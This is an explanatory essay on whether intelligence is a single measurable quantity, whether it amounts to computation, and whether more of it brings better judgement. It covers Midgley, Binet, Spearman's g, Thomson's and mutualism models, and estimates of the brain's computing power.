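# Intelligence as Mental Power: Whether It Is One Quantity, Whether It Is Computation, and Whether More of It Brings Better Judgement

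## What does it mean to think of intelligence as mental muscle-power?

Intelligence usually means the abilities people and other animals use to learn, reason, solve problems and cope with new situations. Psychologists have built tests of it since the early twentieth century, and philosophers have argued about its nature for much longer. Psychologists, philosophers and many other people tend to think of it much as they think of physical strength. They assume that each person has a certain amount, that some people have more than others, and that people with more can do more.

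The British moral philosopher Mary Midgley attacked the idea of intelligence as mental muscle-power in two neighbouring chapters of *What Is Philosophy for?* (2018), "What kind of singularity?" and "Can intelligence be measured?". The singularity is a predicted moment when machines surpass human beings. Bishop's *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* summarises a well-known warning by the physicist Stephen Hawking that robots that can copy themselves and get smarter at an ever faster rate will reach a tipping point and outsmart people. Such a forecast requires intelligence to be something that can keep increasing, which is presumably why the chapter on measurement comes straight after the one on the singularity.

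### Midgley's objections

Midgley denies that reasoning is one activity. She lists what the word covers, from "pondering, brooding, speculating, comparing" through defining, enquiring and doubting to proposing and suggesting. This variety is a problem for a single measure, because someone can be good at one of these activities and bad at another. A barrister, for example, may argue superbly and ponder badly. But different activities can still depend on a common capacity, as running, climbing and carrying all depend on the heart and lungs. Whether the activities of reasoning also share one is a question of fact that her list does not settle.

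Midgley's account of what measurement leaves out starts from consciousness. Kevin Crowe, who reviewed the book in 2024, reports that for Midgley intelligence involves some degree of awareness, because a creature learns from what it did in the past and processes the lesson both intellectually and emotionally. She thinks animals do this and machines made of circuits cannot. Counting right answers on a test doesn't measure any of it. The Tablet (2019) connected the book with what she called "soul blindness", the refusal to accept that reasons and purposes are real and can explain what people do.

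Midgley (2016) told some of the history behind this complaint in an earlier essay, *Souls, Minds, Bodies, and Planets*. Behaviourist psychologists wanted to look scientific, so for much of the twentieth century they banned talk of the inner life and tried to keep the idea of a human machine while dropping the mind inside it. Midgley thinks the attempt failed because the idea of a machine already includes the idea of somebody who designs or uses it. The point applies fairly directly to intelligence, since an engine's horsepower is a real and useful number, but nobody can work out from it where the driver ought to go.

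She ends the book by saying that even the most admirable machines will choose no better than the people who program them, so people had better rely on their own minds. As stated, this is too strong, because chess programs have for decades chosen better moves than their programmers could have found. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, a survey of the psychological literature, Pothos and Widdows (2025) judge that artificial systems now exceed people in essentially all processing characteristics, including speed, memory and retrieval.

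The argument is stronger if "choices" means choices of ends. The programmers gave the chess program the aim of winning, and improving its play would not show whether chess is a good way to spend an afternoon. Many of the problems that people hope cleverer machines will settle are partly about ends. When a city wants a reservoir and the families in the valley want to keep their farms, better calculation can improve the estimates of rainfall and cost. This may narrow the dispute, but it will not end it unless the two sides disagreed only about rainfall and cost.

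Midgley's position reflects her general view of knowledge. In her last interview, Prospect's *Looking at the world as a whole* (2018), she said that truth is "distributed" and found in many places. Her favourite comparison was with the maps at the front of an atlas, which show population, climate and the shape of the land, and none of which makes the others unnecessary. Shand, in *What is Philosophy For? by Mary Midgley*, agrees with most of this and adds that it doesn't justify relativism, since placing a view on the larger map is different from accepting it. On this approach, an intelligence score could be a good map of something, but it would be a mistake to take it for the whole mind.

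In a 2019 review of Midgley, Sharad Pandian pointed out a weakness in this approach. Different descriptions of the same thing sometimes conflict, and Midgley says little about what to do then. "People differ in one general ability" and "people differ in many separate abilities" look more like conflicting claims than like two maps of one country.

### Three claims in one picture

The picture of intelligence as mental power (the single-power view) consists of three claims, and Midgley's objections address different ones. The one-quantity claim is that intelligence is a single quantity by which minds can be ranked from less to more. The computation claim is that this quantity is, or follows from, the amount of computation a mind can perform, where computation means the step-by-step processing of information that computers do. The good-use claim is that a mind with more of this quantity will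 make better decisions. Midgley's list of reasoning activities bears on the first claim, her remarks about consciousness on the second, and her closing remarks about choice on the third.

People often hold the three claims together, but it is possible to accept one without the others. Suppose a family has to decide who should look after a grandmother's savings, and somebody proposes Ruth, who has a good degree in mathematics, finishes the crossword before anyone else and beats them all at chess. Her aunt accepts only the one-quantity claim. She thinks Ruth is plainly the cleverest of the cousins, and she could rank the others too. But she credits Ruth's cleverness to curiosity and wide reading, not to calculation in her head, and she would never trust Ruth with the money because she saw her lose her own in a friend's restaurant.

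Ruth's brother, a programmer, believes that every mental skill is computation and that more computation improves each of them. But he doesn't think the skills add up to a single quantity, because Ruth is very good at computing chess positions and bad at computing other people's motives. He also doubts that skill at either leads to sound decisions. The grandmother finds the talk of computers silly and thinks there are many kinds of cleverness. But in her experience, people with more of any kind make fewer mistakes with money, so she votes for Ruth.

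The brother and the grandmother have had to loosen the wording, because the computation claim and the good-use claim both refer to a single magnitude. Someone who denies that there is one can only apply those claims to each ability separately. The looser versions are still coherent, and many people seem to believe them. So evidence against one of the three claims may not count against the other two, at least in their looser form. But the hope that faster computers will bring wiser decisions depends on all three.

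Some philosophers also reject one of these claims without rejecting them all. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the claim that intelligence is one quantity. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and argue that reducing this ability to a single linear quantity would be arbitrary. Unlike Midgley, they are willing to call machines intelligent. They expect artificial intelligence to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others.

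### From good sense to a score

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, the psychologists who made the first widely used intelligence test, did not describe intelligence as a kind of power. According to DicoPolHiS, a historical dictionary at Le Mans University, a French commission turned to Binet because it wanted to identify schoolchildren who needed special classes but had no uniform classification or effective screening tool. Binet and his student Simon worked from observations in Paris schools and at the Salpêtrière hospital, and in 1905 they published a graded series of tasks.

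They took the tasks to be about judgement, "otherwise called good sense, practical sense, initiative". They called it the one fundamental faculty of intelligence in a passage that New Learning Online's *Binet’s Intelligence Test* reprints. They also described it as the ability to adapt oneself to circumstances, and thought the other intellectual faculties mattered little beside it. New World Encyclopedia's *Alfred Binet* quotes a stronger sentence from the same passage, which says that a person who lacks judgement may be an "imbecile" (then a clinical term), but a person with good judgement never can be.

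Some of the tasks matched this definition poorly. One of the easiest was to follow an object with the eyes, and one of the harder ones was to repeat a long string of random numbers from memory, neither of which has much to do with good sense. *The Binet-Simon Measuring Scale for Intelligence*, an article of 1911, lists the tasks for each year of age in a later version of the scale. An eight-year-old had to count money and name four colours, and a thirteen-year-old had to explain the differences between abstract terms. According to the article, the purpose was still to estimate a child's judgement, initiative and adaptability, not what the child had learnt at school.

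Binet cared about judgement, but he also cared about measurement, as later psychologists did. He and Simon wrote of a "level" of natural intelligence, and an introduction to their paper, *New Methods for the Diagnosis of Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, describes the method as a measure of the present state of general intelligence. They compared a child with other children to decide about schooling, but later users increasingly read the result as the amount of something the child possessed.

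Much of this change took place in the United States. Crump's university textbook chapter *Intelligence Testing* (2021) describes how the Stanford-Binet, the American adaptation, became one of the first intelligence tests widely used there, and how the eugenics movement, which wanted to control who had children, used such tests for its own purposes. Some contemporaries objected. *The Meaning of a Binet Score*, a 1919 article, accepts Binet's work and the tests, and criticises only how Americans had used them. The language of power also appeared in psychological theory. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor to explain why test scores rise together, and Pothos and Widdows note that this factor later became associated with "mental energy".

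### What the numbers are

The early scale gave each child a mental age, the age at which a typical child performed equally well. Sharp's *Intelligence testing* describes how testers then expressed mental age as a percentage of actual age, called the intelligence quotient, or IQ. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. The method does not work for adults, because a clever forty-year-old does not perform like a typical fifty-year-old.

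Modern testers therefore compare people with others of their own age. They subtract the age group's average score from the person's score and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. The result is usually written *z*, and the IQ is 100 + 15 × *z*. If the average is 40 points and the standard deviation is 8, someone with 52 points is one and a half standard deviations above average and has an IQ of 122.5. About two people in three have an IQ between 85 and 115, and about one in forty-four has an IQ above 130.

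An IQ score thus shows where a person stands relative to other people. A person with an IQ of 120 is not a fifth more intelligent than a person with an IQ of 100, because the scale has no zero point. The mean of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 are conventions. Some test makers have used a standard deviation of 16 instead, which gives everyone above the average a slightly higher score for the same performance.

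Most arguments about intelligence also depend on correlations. A correlation, written *r*, is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together. At 1 they rise in perfect step, at 0 there is no straight-line relation between them, and at −1 one falls exactly as the other rises. Suppose the scores on two tests, both on the IQ scale, have a correlation of 0.5. People who score 130 on the first test, two standard deviations above average, will score 115 on average on the second, which is one standard deviation above average. Although this correlation is substantial, about one in eight of these high scorers will fall below 100 on the second test if the scores follow the usual bell-shaped curve. A correlation describes a pattern across a group and does not show what causes it.

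### Ability, rationality and judgement

People call someone "smart" for at least three things. Ability is what a person can do when they try, for instance on a test. Rationality means holding beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals. Judgement, in the sense relevant to the good-use claim, is seeing what matters in a particular case, which goals are worth pursuing, and when not to trust one's own reasoning.

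Ruth's restaurant shows the difference. She had the ability to check the business plan in an evening. If she believed her friend's sales figures because she wanted them to be true, her rationality failed. If she never realised that she was too fond of the friend to assess the plan, or that the friendship was worth more to her than the return, her judgement failed.

A person can also be rational without having good judgement. A man who wants above all to ruin his neighbour, and who gathers accurate information and picks effective means, is rational by the definition just given, but few people would praise his judgement. Binet and Simon's "good sense" includes part of judgement, since adapting to circumstances requires noticing them. But they were assessing schoolchildren, and adapting to circumstances does not obviously include asking whether an end is worth having, which philosophers have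 usually put near the centre of judgement.

### What the comparison with muscle gets right

There are good reasons to compare intelligence with strength. Strength is partly general. Although one athlete sprints better and another jumps higher, people who do well at one physical task tend to do well at others, so it makes sense to call someone fit without naming a sport. If mental abilities go together in a similar way, it makes sense to call someone clever without naming a subject. Intelligence scores also help to predict outcomes including longevity, health, job performance and academic success (Pothos and Widdows).

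Muscle-power can be multiplied and added in ways that IQ cannot. A lifter who raises 100 kilograms raises twice as much as one who raises 50, and two people together can shift a piano that neither could move alone. But nobody can say what twice an IQ of 100 would be, and two people who each score 100 do not make up a mind that scores 200. Physical fitness is also not a single substance in the body, even though it is partly general. It depends on heart, lungs, muscle and training, which a person can have in different proportions.

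Comparing intelligence to muscle-power is most likely to mislead people about decisions. People don't assume that the strongest worker in a removal firm is therefore the best person to decide which house to empty. If he has the wrong address, his strength only means that he empties the wrong house faster. The same inference seems natural with intelligence because people also make decisions with their minds. They may therefore assume that whatever makes someone good at solving puzzles also helps them choose which puzzles to care about.

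## Why do scores on different mental tests rise together?

Most of the support for the claim that intelligence is one quantity comes from the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. A woman with a large vocabulary, for example, is probably also better than average at continuing a number series and picturing how a shape will look from behind. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold.

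Correlations between scores on different mental tests are hardly ever negative, though nothing in arithmetic guarantees this. Skills could correlate negatively if they competed for a child's time, so that good violinists were on average bad at algebra. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), point out that the pattern does not depend on the exact tasks and appears in a variety of populations. Psychologists mostly agree about the pattern but disagree about what produces it.

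### Spearman's schoolchildren

Spearman arrived at his general factor in 1904 by comparing how schoolchildren ranked on different abilities. At a village school he tested how well the children could tell apart similar musical notes, shades and weights. He estimated their intelligence from the teacher's ranking of their cleverness and the two oldest pupils' separate rankings of their "sharpness and common sense out of school". At a preparatory school he used the boys' examination results, adjusted for age, their ability to distinguish notes, and their rank in music. The correlations below come from the 22 boys who were taking music lessons.

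| | French | English | Mathematics | Telling notes apart | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Telling notes apart | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, and they form what Spearman called a hierarchy. Each of the other subjects correlates more highly with classics than with any other subject, and the numbers nearly always fall from left to right and from top to bottom. Spearman inferred that when two activities are not too alike, they correlate only because both draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The subjects draw on it to different degrees, classics most and music least. The phrase in brackets leaves open whether they share one power or several. Spearman declined to discuss what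 the function was, and said that his law needed much more evidence.

Spearman relied on small samples and on a correction for errors of measurement. Such errors make correlations look smaller than they are, and his formula estimates what they would be without errors. In the village school, the correction raised the average correlation between the intelligence rankings and the sensory rankings from 0.38 to about 1. Spearman concluded that whatever is common to the different kinds of intelligence is the same as whatever is common to the senses. But the method was not very exact, since one of his corrected values for the preparatory school was 1.04 and a true correlation cannot exceed 1.

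Spearman also estimated that common sense had a correlation of 0.98 with general intelligence, but his measure of common sense was the opinion of two schoolchildren about their friends. If the estimate were reliable, it would strongly support the good-use claim, since common sense is close to what Binet called judgement.

### A general factor in numbers

Factor analysis, which grew out of Spearman's work, is a family of methods for finding a few unobserved variables, called factors, that would account for a table of correlations. A test's loading is its correlation with a factor. If only one factor connects the tests, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings.

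Suppose four tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on a general factor, usually written *g*. The first two tests then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The table below shows the correlations between all four tests.

| | Number series (0.7) | Shape puzzles (0.6) | Digit memory (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (0.8) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Number series (0.7) | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Shape puzzles (0.6) | | | 0.30 |

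There are three ways to divide four tests into two pairs, and each gives the same result when the two correlations are multiplied:

- 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

Each product equals 0.168 because it contains each of the four loadings once (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5). A psychologist who had only the correlations could calculate the loadings from them. Multiplying vocabulary's correlations with number series and shape puzzles, then dividing by the correlation between those two, gives 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64. This is the square of vocabulary's loading, so the loading is 0.8 and the factor accounts for 64% of the differences between people in vocabulary scores.

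In *The Abilities of Man*, Spearman (1927) used the equal products to test his theory. In the school table, the three products for classics, French, English and mathematics are about 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. These differ, but with so few boys some difference is likely by chance. He then applied the test to seven bodily measurements of 3,000 men. These measurements also all correlate positively. Head breadth and face breadth correlate at 0.618, and middle finger and forearm at 0.846, so their product is 0.52. But pairing head breadth with finger and face breadth with forearm gives a product of only 0.04. The head and face measurements vary together, as do the finger and forearm measurements, and one factor of bodily size cannot account for the table. Positive correlations alone therefore do not show that a single factor connects a set of measurements.

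Mental tests come closer than bodies do, but they also form clusters. In 1904, Spearman found that what two Latin exercises had in common only partly overlapped with what two French exercises had in common. Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist, proposed seven "primary mental abilities" in 1938, including verbal fluency and spatial visualisation. Pothos and Widdows explain that separate abilities need not conflict with Spearman's general factor if they form a hierarchy. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports wide consensus on such a hierarchy, with Spearman's factor at the top.

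### Mental energy

By 1927 Spearman had hypothesized that the factor came from a general supply of "mental energy" in each person, which drives many specific "engines", probably different systems of nerve cells. A test score would depend on how much energy the person had and how efficient the relevant engine was. This is close to the idea of intelligence as muscle-power, with one supply of strength used for every mental task.

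Much of Spearman's evidence for this energy came from competition between tasks. In one of the experiments he cited, Lehmann measured how hard a person could pull on a recording device while doing sums. The pull was 27.5 units, a fifth less than the 34.5 Lehmann expected without the sums. Wirth had found that however people directed or spread their attention across the visual field, their total power to notice small changes in brightness stayed the same. Both results suggest that different mental activities share a limited supply of something.

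But these experiments compare the same person under different conditions. They could have produced these results even if everyone had the same supply of mental energy. The supply can explain the positive manifold only if it varies from person to person and that variation affects all the tests. Spearman treated individual differences as a separate matter that still needed checking. He also allowed that a cautious reader could say only that the mind behaves "as if" it had such an energy.

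Later psychologists have proposed more definite causes of *g*, such as the speed of information processing, working memory (the ability to keep information in mind while using it), brain size and the efficiency of nerve cells. Van der Maas and colleagues agree that these play a major part in intelligence, but note that none is generally accepted as the single cause of *g*.

### Thomson's many small processes

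Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, argued from 1916 that test scores can rise together without a general power. In his sampling model, the mind contains many small processes, each test draws on some of them, and a person's strength in one process is unrelated to their strength in another.

Suppose there are 10,000 processes, all equally variable, and a test score is the sum of the ones the test uses. The vocabulary test uses a random 64% of them, number series 49%, shape puzzles 36% and digit memory 25%. Vocabulary then draws on 6,400 processes and number series on 4,900. Because the samples are random, about 49% of the processes used in vocabulary are also used in number series, so the tests share about 3,136. The correlation between two such sums is the number of shared processes divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

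3,136 ÷ √(6,400 × 4,900) = 3,136 ÷ 5,600 = 0.56

The general factor gave the same correlation. The expected correlation between any two tests is the square root of the product of their shares. The square roots of 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so the other five correlations also match those from the general factor, and the products are equal again. A psychologist with only these scores could not tell whether Spearman or Thomson was right.

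The factor corresponds to a person's total strength across all 10,000 processes in Thomson's model. This total has a correlation of 0.8 with the vocabulary score, which is exactly the loading. But the total is not a power that the person uses. Strengthening one process would improve only the tests that draw on it, whereas an increase in Spearman's energy should improve every test score.

The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, who both defended *g*, raised three objections to the sampling model. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, although one would expect them to use few processes. Some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. And brain damage sometimes destroys one ability while sparing the rest, although on Thomson's account most damage should affect many tests a little.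 In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017), van der Maas, Kan and colleagues doubt that all the observations behind these objections are robust. The first two objections also assume that we can judge how many processes a test uses, and which ones, by looking at it.

### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities rise together because each helps the others to develop. A child with a better short-term memory can learn better strategies, and better strategies help her use her memory more efficiently. They called this mutualism, and they adapted an equation that ecologists use for populations of species that benefit one another:

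dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of one mental process, such as memory, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing. The first term describes how the process grows without help from the others. In that term, aᵢ sets the pace of growth, and Kᵢ is a limit that depends on factors such as the size and speed of the brain systems involved. Growth accelerates while xᵢ is small, because the bracket is close to 1, and stops as xᵢ approaches Kᵢ and the bracket shrinks to zero.

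The second term adds the help from other processes. Mᵢⱼ is how much process *j* (vocabulary, say) helps process *i*. It is multiplied by xⱼ because a large vocabulary helps more than a small one, and Σⱼ adds up the help from all the other processes. In the model, M is the same for everyone, while people differ in their limits and growth rates.

A process stops growing when its level (xᵢ) equals its own limit (Kᵢ) plus the help it receives from the other processes (Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ), or xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. In the main simulation there were sixteen processes, with limits that averaged 3, and every M was 0.05. A typical process would stop at 3 without help but reaches 12 with it, because 3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 12. Suppose that one child's limit for memory is 4 and her other limits are all 3. The higher memory limit raises all her abilities. When the sixteen equations are solved together, her memory ends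 up about 1.14 higher than it would have been, and each of her other abilities ends up about 0.19 higher.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose sixteen mental processes helped one another but had uncorrelated limits. The correlations between the final scores were all positive and close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. Without the help, the correlations fell to about zero. They were again close to 0.5 when the researchers removed the help but made the limits correlate, as they would if they all depended on one resource. To get clusters like those in real tests, the researchers made the help stronger within groups of processes than between them.

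The model also fits the results of a long-term study published by Bayley in 1949, which found almost no correlation between children's scores in their first three years and their scores at eighteen. In the model's equation, early levels depend mainly on starting points and rates of growth, which do not affect final levels. If scores reflected a supply of mental energy, it would be harder to explain why infant scores predict adult scores so poorly, though infant tests may well measure something else.

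### Overlapping attention

*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) is a newer version of Thomson's idea. It replaces his single pool of small processes with two kinds. General processes of attention and control, such as keeping a goal in mind and resisting distraction, are useful for many kinds of problem. Other processes are specific to words, numbers or shapes. Burgoyne et al. (2022) explain that, under this theory, all tests correlate because they draw on the general processes, while tests with similar content form clusters because only they share specific processes as well.

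The theory also treats the general processes as a bottleneck. Suppose difficult verbal puzzles require someone to keep several relations in mind and to know the words. If she can keep the relations in mind on 60% of puzzles and knows the words on 90%, and the two are independent, she will solve 54%. Learning every word in the dictionary would raise this only to 60%. In Thomson's model, by contrast, scores are sums, so enough strength in one process can always make up for weakness in another.

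Process overlap theory is a rival to *g* if *g* is supposed to be a single power, because the theory involves several processes and different tests can use different ones. If *g* is simply whatever produces the positive manifold, overlapping attention processes may be what it is. A defender of *g* titled a 2016 reply *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory*.

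### How to tell the explanations apart

Van der Maas and colleagues note that a mutualism model in which all the interactions are equal implies exactly the same table of correlations as a model with one factor and equal loadings. More correlations of the same kind therefore won't settle which model is right, and researchers have to look at how abilities change.

Mutualism implies that a child with a strong vocabulary should later improve more in reasoning than her current reasoning score alone would predict, and the other way round. A 2017 study by Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested this in 785 people aged 14 to 25, who were assessed twice, about a year and a half apart. People who began with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and people who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model in which a general factor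 drove both. This is good evidence that the two abilities influence each other, but it does not show that such influence produces the whole positive manifold. The study was also observational, so an unmeasured factor, such as schooling, may have affected both.

Gilles Gignac argues that if abilities become correlated by helping one another, the correlations should be lower in young children and increase as they grow up, but he says the general factor is already stable from about age three. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong.

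Training would be a more direct test, since it changes one ability and lets us see whether others change too. Gains from practice usually spread weakly and only to closely related skills, which is a problem for a simple version of mutualism. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that their model needs only weak and scattered interactions, and works even if some are negative. They are right about the model, but the weaker the interactions it needs, the harder it is for a training study to count against it. Weak transfer is not a problem for believers in *g*, who can say that practice improved a specific ability without changing *g*.

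John Protzko and Roberto Colom argued in 2021 that damage to one part of the cortex tends to harm particular abilities rather than all of them. They thought this counted against models in which a loss in one ability must spread to the others, but fitted some versions of both general-factor theory and Thomson's sampling model. Jensen and Eysenck interpreted the same kind of evidence in nearly the opposite way. The injury evidence doesn't refute mutualism in development, because abilities that helped each other grow in childhood might no longer depend on each other in adulthood.

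Attention is the obvious place to look for process overlap. Burgoyne et al. review evidence that the ability to control attention accounts for many of the correlations between broader abilities, including the link that impressed Spearman, between intelligence and the ability to tell similar sensations apart. But someone who believes in a single cause could accept this evidence and say that attention control is that cause. The question would then be whether attention control is one ability or several.

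### Is the general factor a real thing?

The best-known attack on *g* is in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) by the biologist Stephen Jay Gould. He accused Spearman and his successors of reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. Factor analysis produces a number that summarises correlations, and Gould thought psychologists had mistaken this summary for an object in the head. He also pointed out that the same correlations can yield one large general factor or, as in Thurstone's work, several factors of similar importance, depending on how the analyst describes them.

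The first part of this is a fair warning, and Spearman's "as if" suggests that he was partly aware of it. The second part is weaker. When analysts use several factors for mental tests and allow them to correlate, the factors correlate positively, and a general factor reappears one level up. The overlap remains even if the analyst chooses to describe it in another way.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi made a more technical argument in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). If all the correlations in a table are positive, the table's largest component must have positive loadings for every test, so finding such a general factor adds nothing to the discovery that the tests correlate. Shalizi also simulated scores from a version of Thomson's model with hundreds of independent abilities, and factor analysis still found a strong general factor. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart,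 2024) cites similar criticisms by Glymour and Johnson, who argue that factor analysis can show that a common cause is possible but cannot rule out other causes of the same pattern.

Defenders of *g* have three main replies. One is that the factor is stable. In *Just One g*, Wendy Johnson and colleagues (2004) gave 436 adults three batteries of tests and found that the batteries' general factors correlated at 0.99 or higher. So the factor does not depend on one psychologist's choice of tests. But Thomson's model implies the same result, because if every test in two large batteries draws at random on the same 10,000 processes, both general factors correspond to the total of those processes.

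Defenders also point to heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Claire Haworth and colleagues (2010) combined data on 11,000 pairs of twins and estimated that the heritability of general ability was 41% at age nine and 66% at seventeen. These estimates make it hard to dismiss the factor as meaningless, but they don't show that it is a single thing, because a sum of many heritable parts is also heritable. In van der Maas and colleagues' model, genes influence each limit K separately, and heritability still increases with age.

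General scores predict results at school and at work, but an average can predict well without being a cause. A country's price index, for example, helps forecast wages but doesn't raise the price of bread.

### Did testers choose only tests that agree?

Shalizi suspected that tests correlate because testers throw out the ones that don't. Richardson, in *Understanding Intelligence*, makes a similar complaint about the items within tests. He says that test makers keep items that produce the pattern of scores they expect, then present that pattern as evidence that the test is valid. He contrasts this with medical tests, where scientists know from independent research how a reading depends on what is happening inside the body.

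Test selection probably makes the correlations tidier, but it is unlikely to account for all of them. The masters at Spearman's preparatory school did not choose Latin and mathematics in order to get correlated marks. A better check would be to include abilities that ordinary intelligence tests leave out, such as some of those listed by the American psychologist Howard Gardner. His theory of multiple intelligences, first published in 1983, includes linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal and intrapersonal intelligence (understanding oneself). He later added an ability to recognise and classify living things. Gardner holds that these intelligences are relatively independent.

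Beth Visser and colleagues (2006), in *Beyond g*, gave 200 adults two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalist and interpersonal tests all had substantial loadings on a general factor. The bodily tests had much lower loadings, and the musical and intrapersonal tests were also less closely connected with the factor. Gardner objected that many of the tests depended on language and logic, whatever they were supposed to measure. That may be true of a written test of social understanding, but he and his followers have not produced a set of better tests whose scores are independent of one another. Gardner is right that people value many things an IQ test leaves out, but on the present evidence several of his intelligences are not independent. The abilities that involve reasoning go together, and bodily skill is largely separate.

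### A thermometer or an index

Van der Maas and colleagues compare two ways to understand a factor. It may be like temperature, which really exists and causes the readings on several thermometers to rise and fall together. Or it may be like an economic index, which goes up when most companies do well because their results determine it. Spearman hypothesized that *g* is like temperature and causes scores on different tests to rise together. For Kovacs and Conway (2019), IQ is an index of specific abilities and does not reflect an underlying general one.

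The general factor shows that there is a real pattern to explain and that a single score can describe part of it fairly well, but it doesn't identify the cause. We can rank people by their general scores and use the ranking to predict something about how they would do on tests they haven't taken. But the score may be an index that combines several abilities rather than a measure of one quantity. If so, two people could have the same score for different reasons, one because of an exceptional memory and the other because of a gift for language. They would be equally intelligent only in the sense that their different abilities combine to give the same score.

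## Is intelligence an amount of computation?

A general score may combine several abilities, but all of them could still depend on how much computing a brain can do. In the strong form of this claim, intelligence is computing capacity, so a mind with more capacity is more intelligent by definition. In the weak form, computation is the most reliable means to intelligence. Someone who accepts only the weak form can believe that two minds with the same capacity differ greatly in intelligence because one uses it better.

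### How much computing does a brain do?

Forecasters of human-level machines have often started from an estimate of the brain's computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because programs for robot vision already did a similar job. He assumed that the retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. That comes to a billion instructions per second. Since the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, he concluded that a computer would need about 100 trillion instructions per second to match human behaviour.

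In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) counted connections instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 20,000 trillion calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil thought such differences hardly mattered to his forecast. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every year, a factor of 200 delays the date by less than eight years.

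It is hard to say which estimate is better. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), by Hanson and others, Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina is typical of the brain, because the retina is flat and highly specialised. He added that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which by Moravec's method would give 1 to 10 trillion instructions per second. Sandberg's own rough count of signals in the cortex gave 10,000 trillion. Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than the number of neurons, because evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one large one.

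Moravec also appealed to chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of an ordinary computer running 3 trillion instructions per second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a whole brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so that their close match supported the estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction. If Deep Blue had needed only a tenth of the computing power to win, a three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

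The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether a lack of computing power had held researchers back. Moravec's examples of steady progress were chess, image analysis, and the recognition of speech and handwriting. Hanson noted that many researchers had avoided these fields because they thought processing power limited progress there, and had chosen fields where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. Moravec answered that most human skill is unconscious and needs vast amounts of both computation and knowledge. Later developments mostly support Moravec's view, because language models acquire much of their knowledge by processing enormous amounts of text.

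Moravec defended the weak form. He called computer power "the pacing factor" for artificial intelligence, but only under the circumstances of the time. He also calculated that cutting 1,000 researchers to ten and spending the savings on supercomputers would make the hardware ready in year 14 instead of year 20. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error to make use of it.

Moravec also estimated that a person does general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction per second, which is a problem for the strong form. He thought a computer would need 100 trillion instructions per second to imitate the brain, yet a person cannot reliably do one step of long division in a second, because the brain's capacity is organised for seeing, moving and talking. The hardware he hoped for has also arrived roughly on time. A consumer graphics card sold in 2022 performs about 80 trillion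 arithmetical operations per second, but it has no intelligence without a suitable program.

Kurzweil's view is harder to classify. He wrote that hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human levels of ability, and he expected scientists to get the software by copying the design of the brain. But according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument in his 2005 book, he dated the singularity to the mid-2040s because the computing capacity produced each year would then be a billion times that of all human brains. In choosing the date this way, he treated capacity as if it were intelligence. AI Impacts also notes that he argued software would improve fast but did not show that it would be ready when the hardware was.

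### A mind that runs faster

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. The usual example is an emulation, a computer model of a whole brain that thinks as the original did. According to *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed amount to about four and a half years of uninterrupted work.

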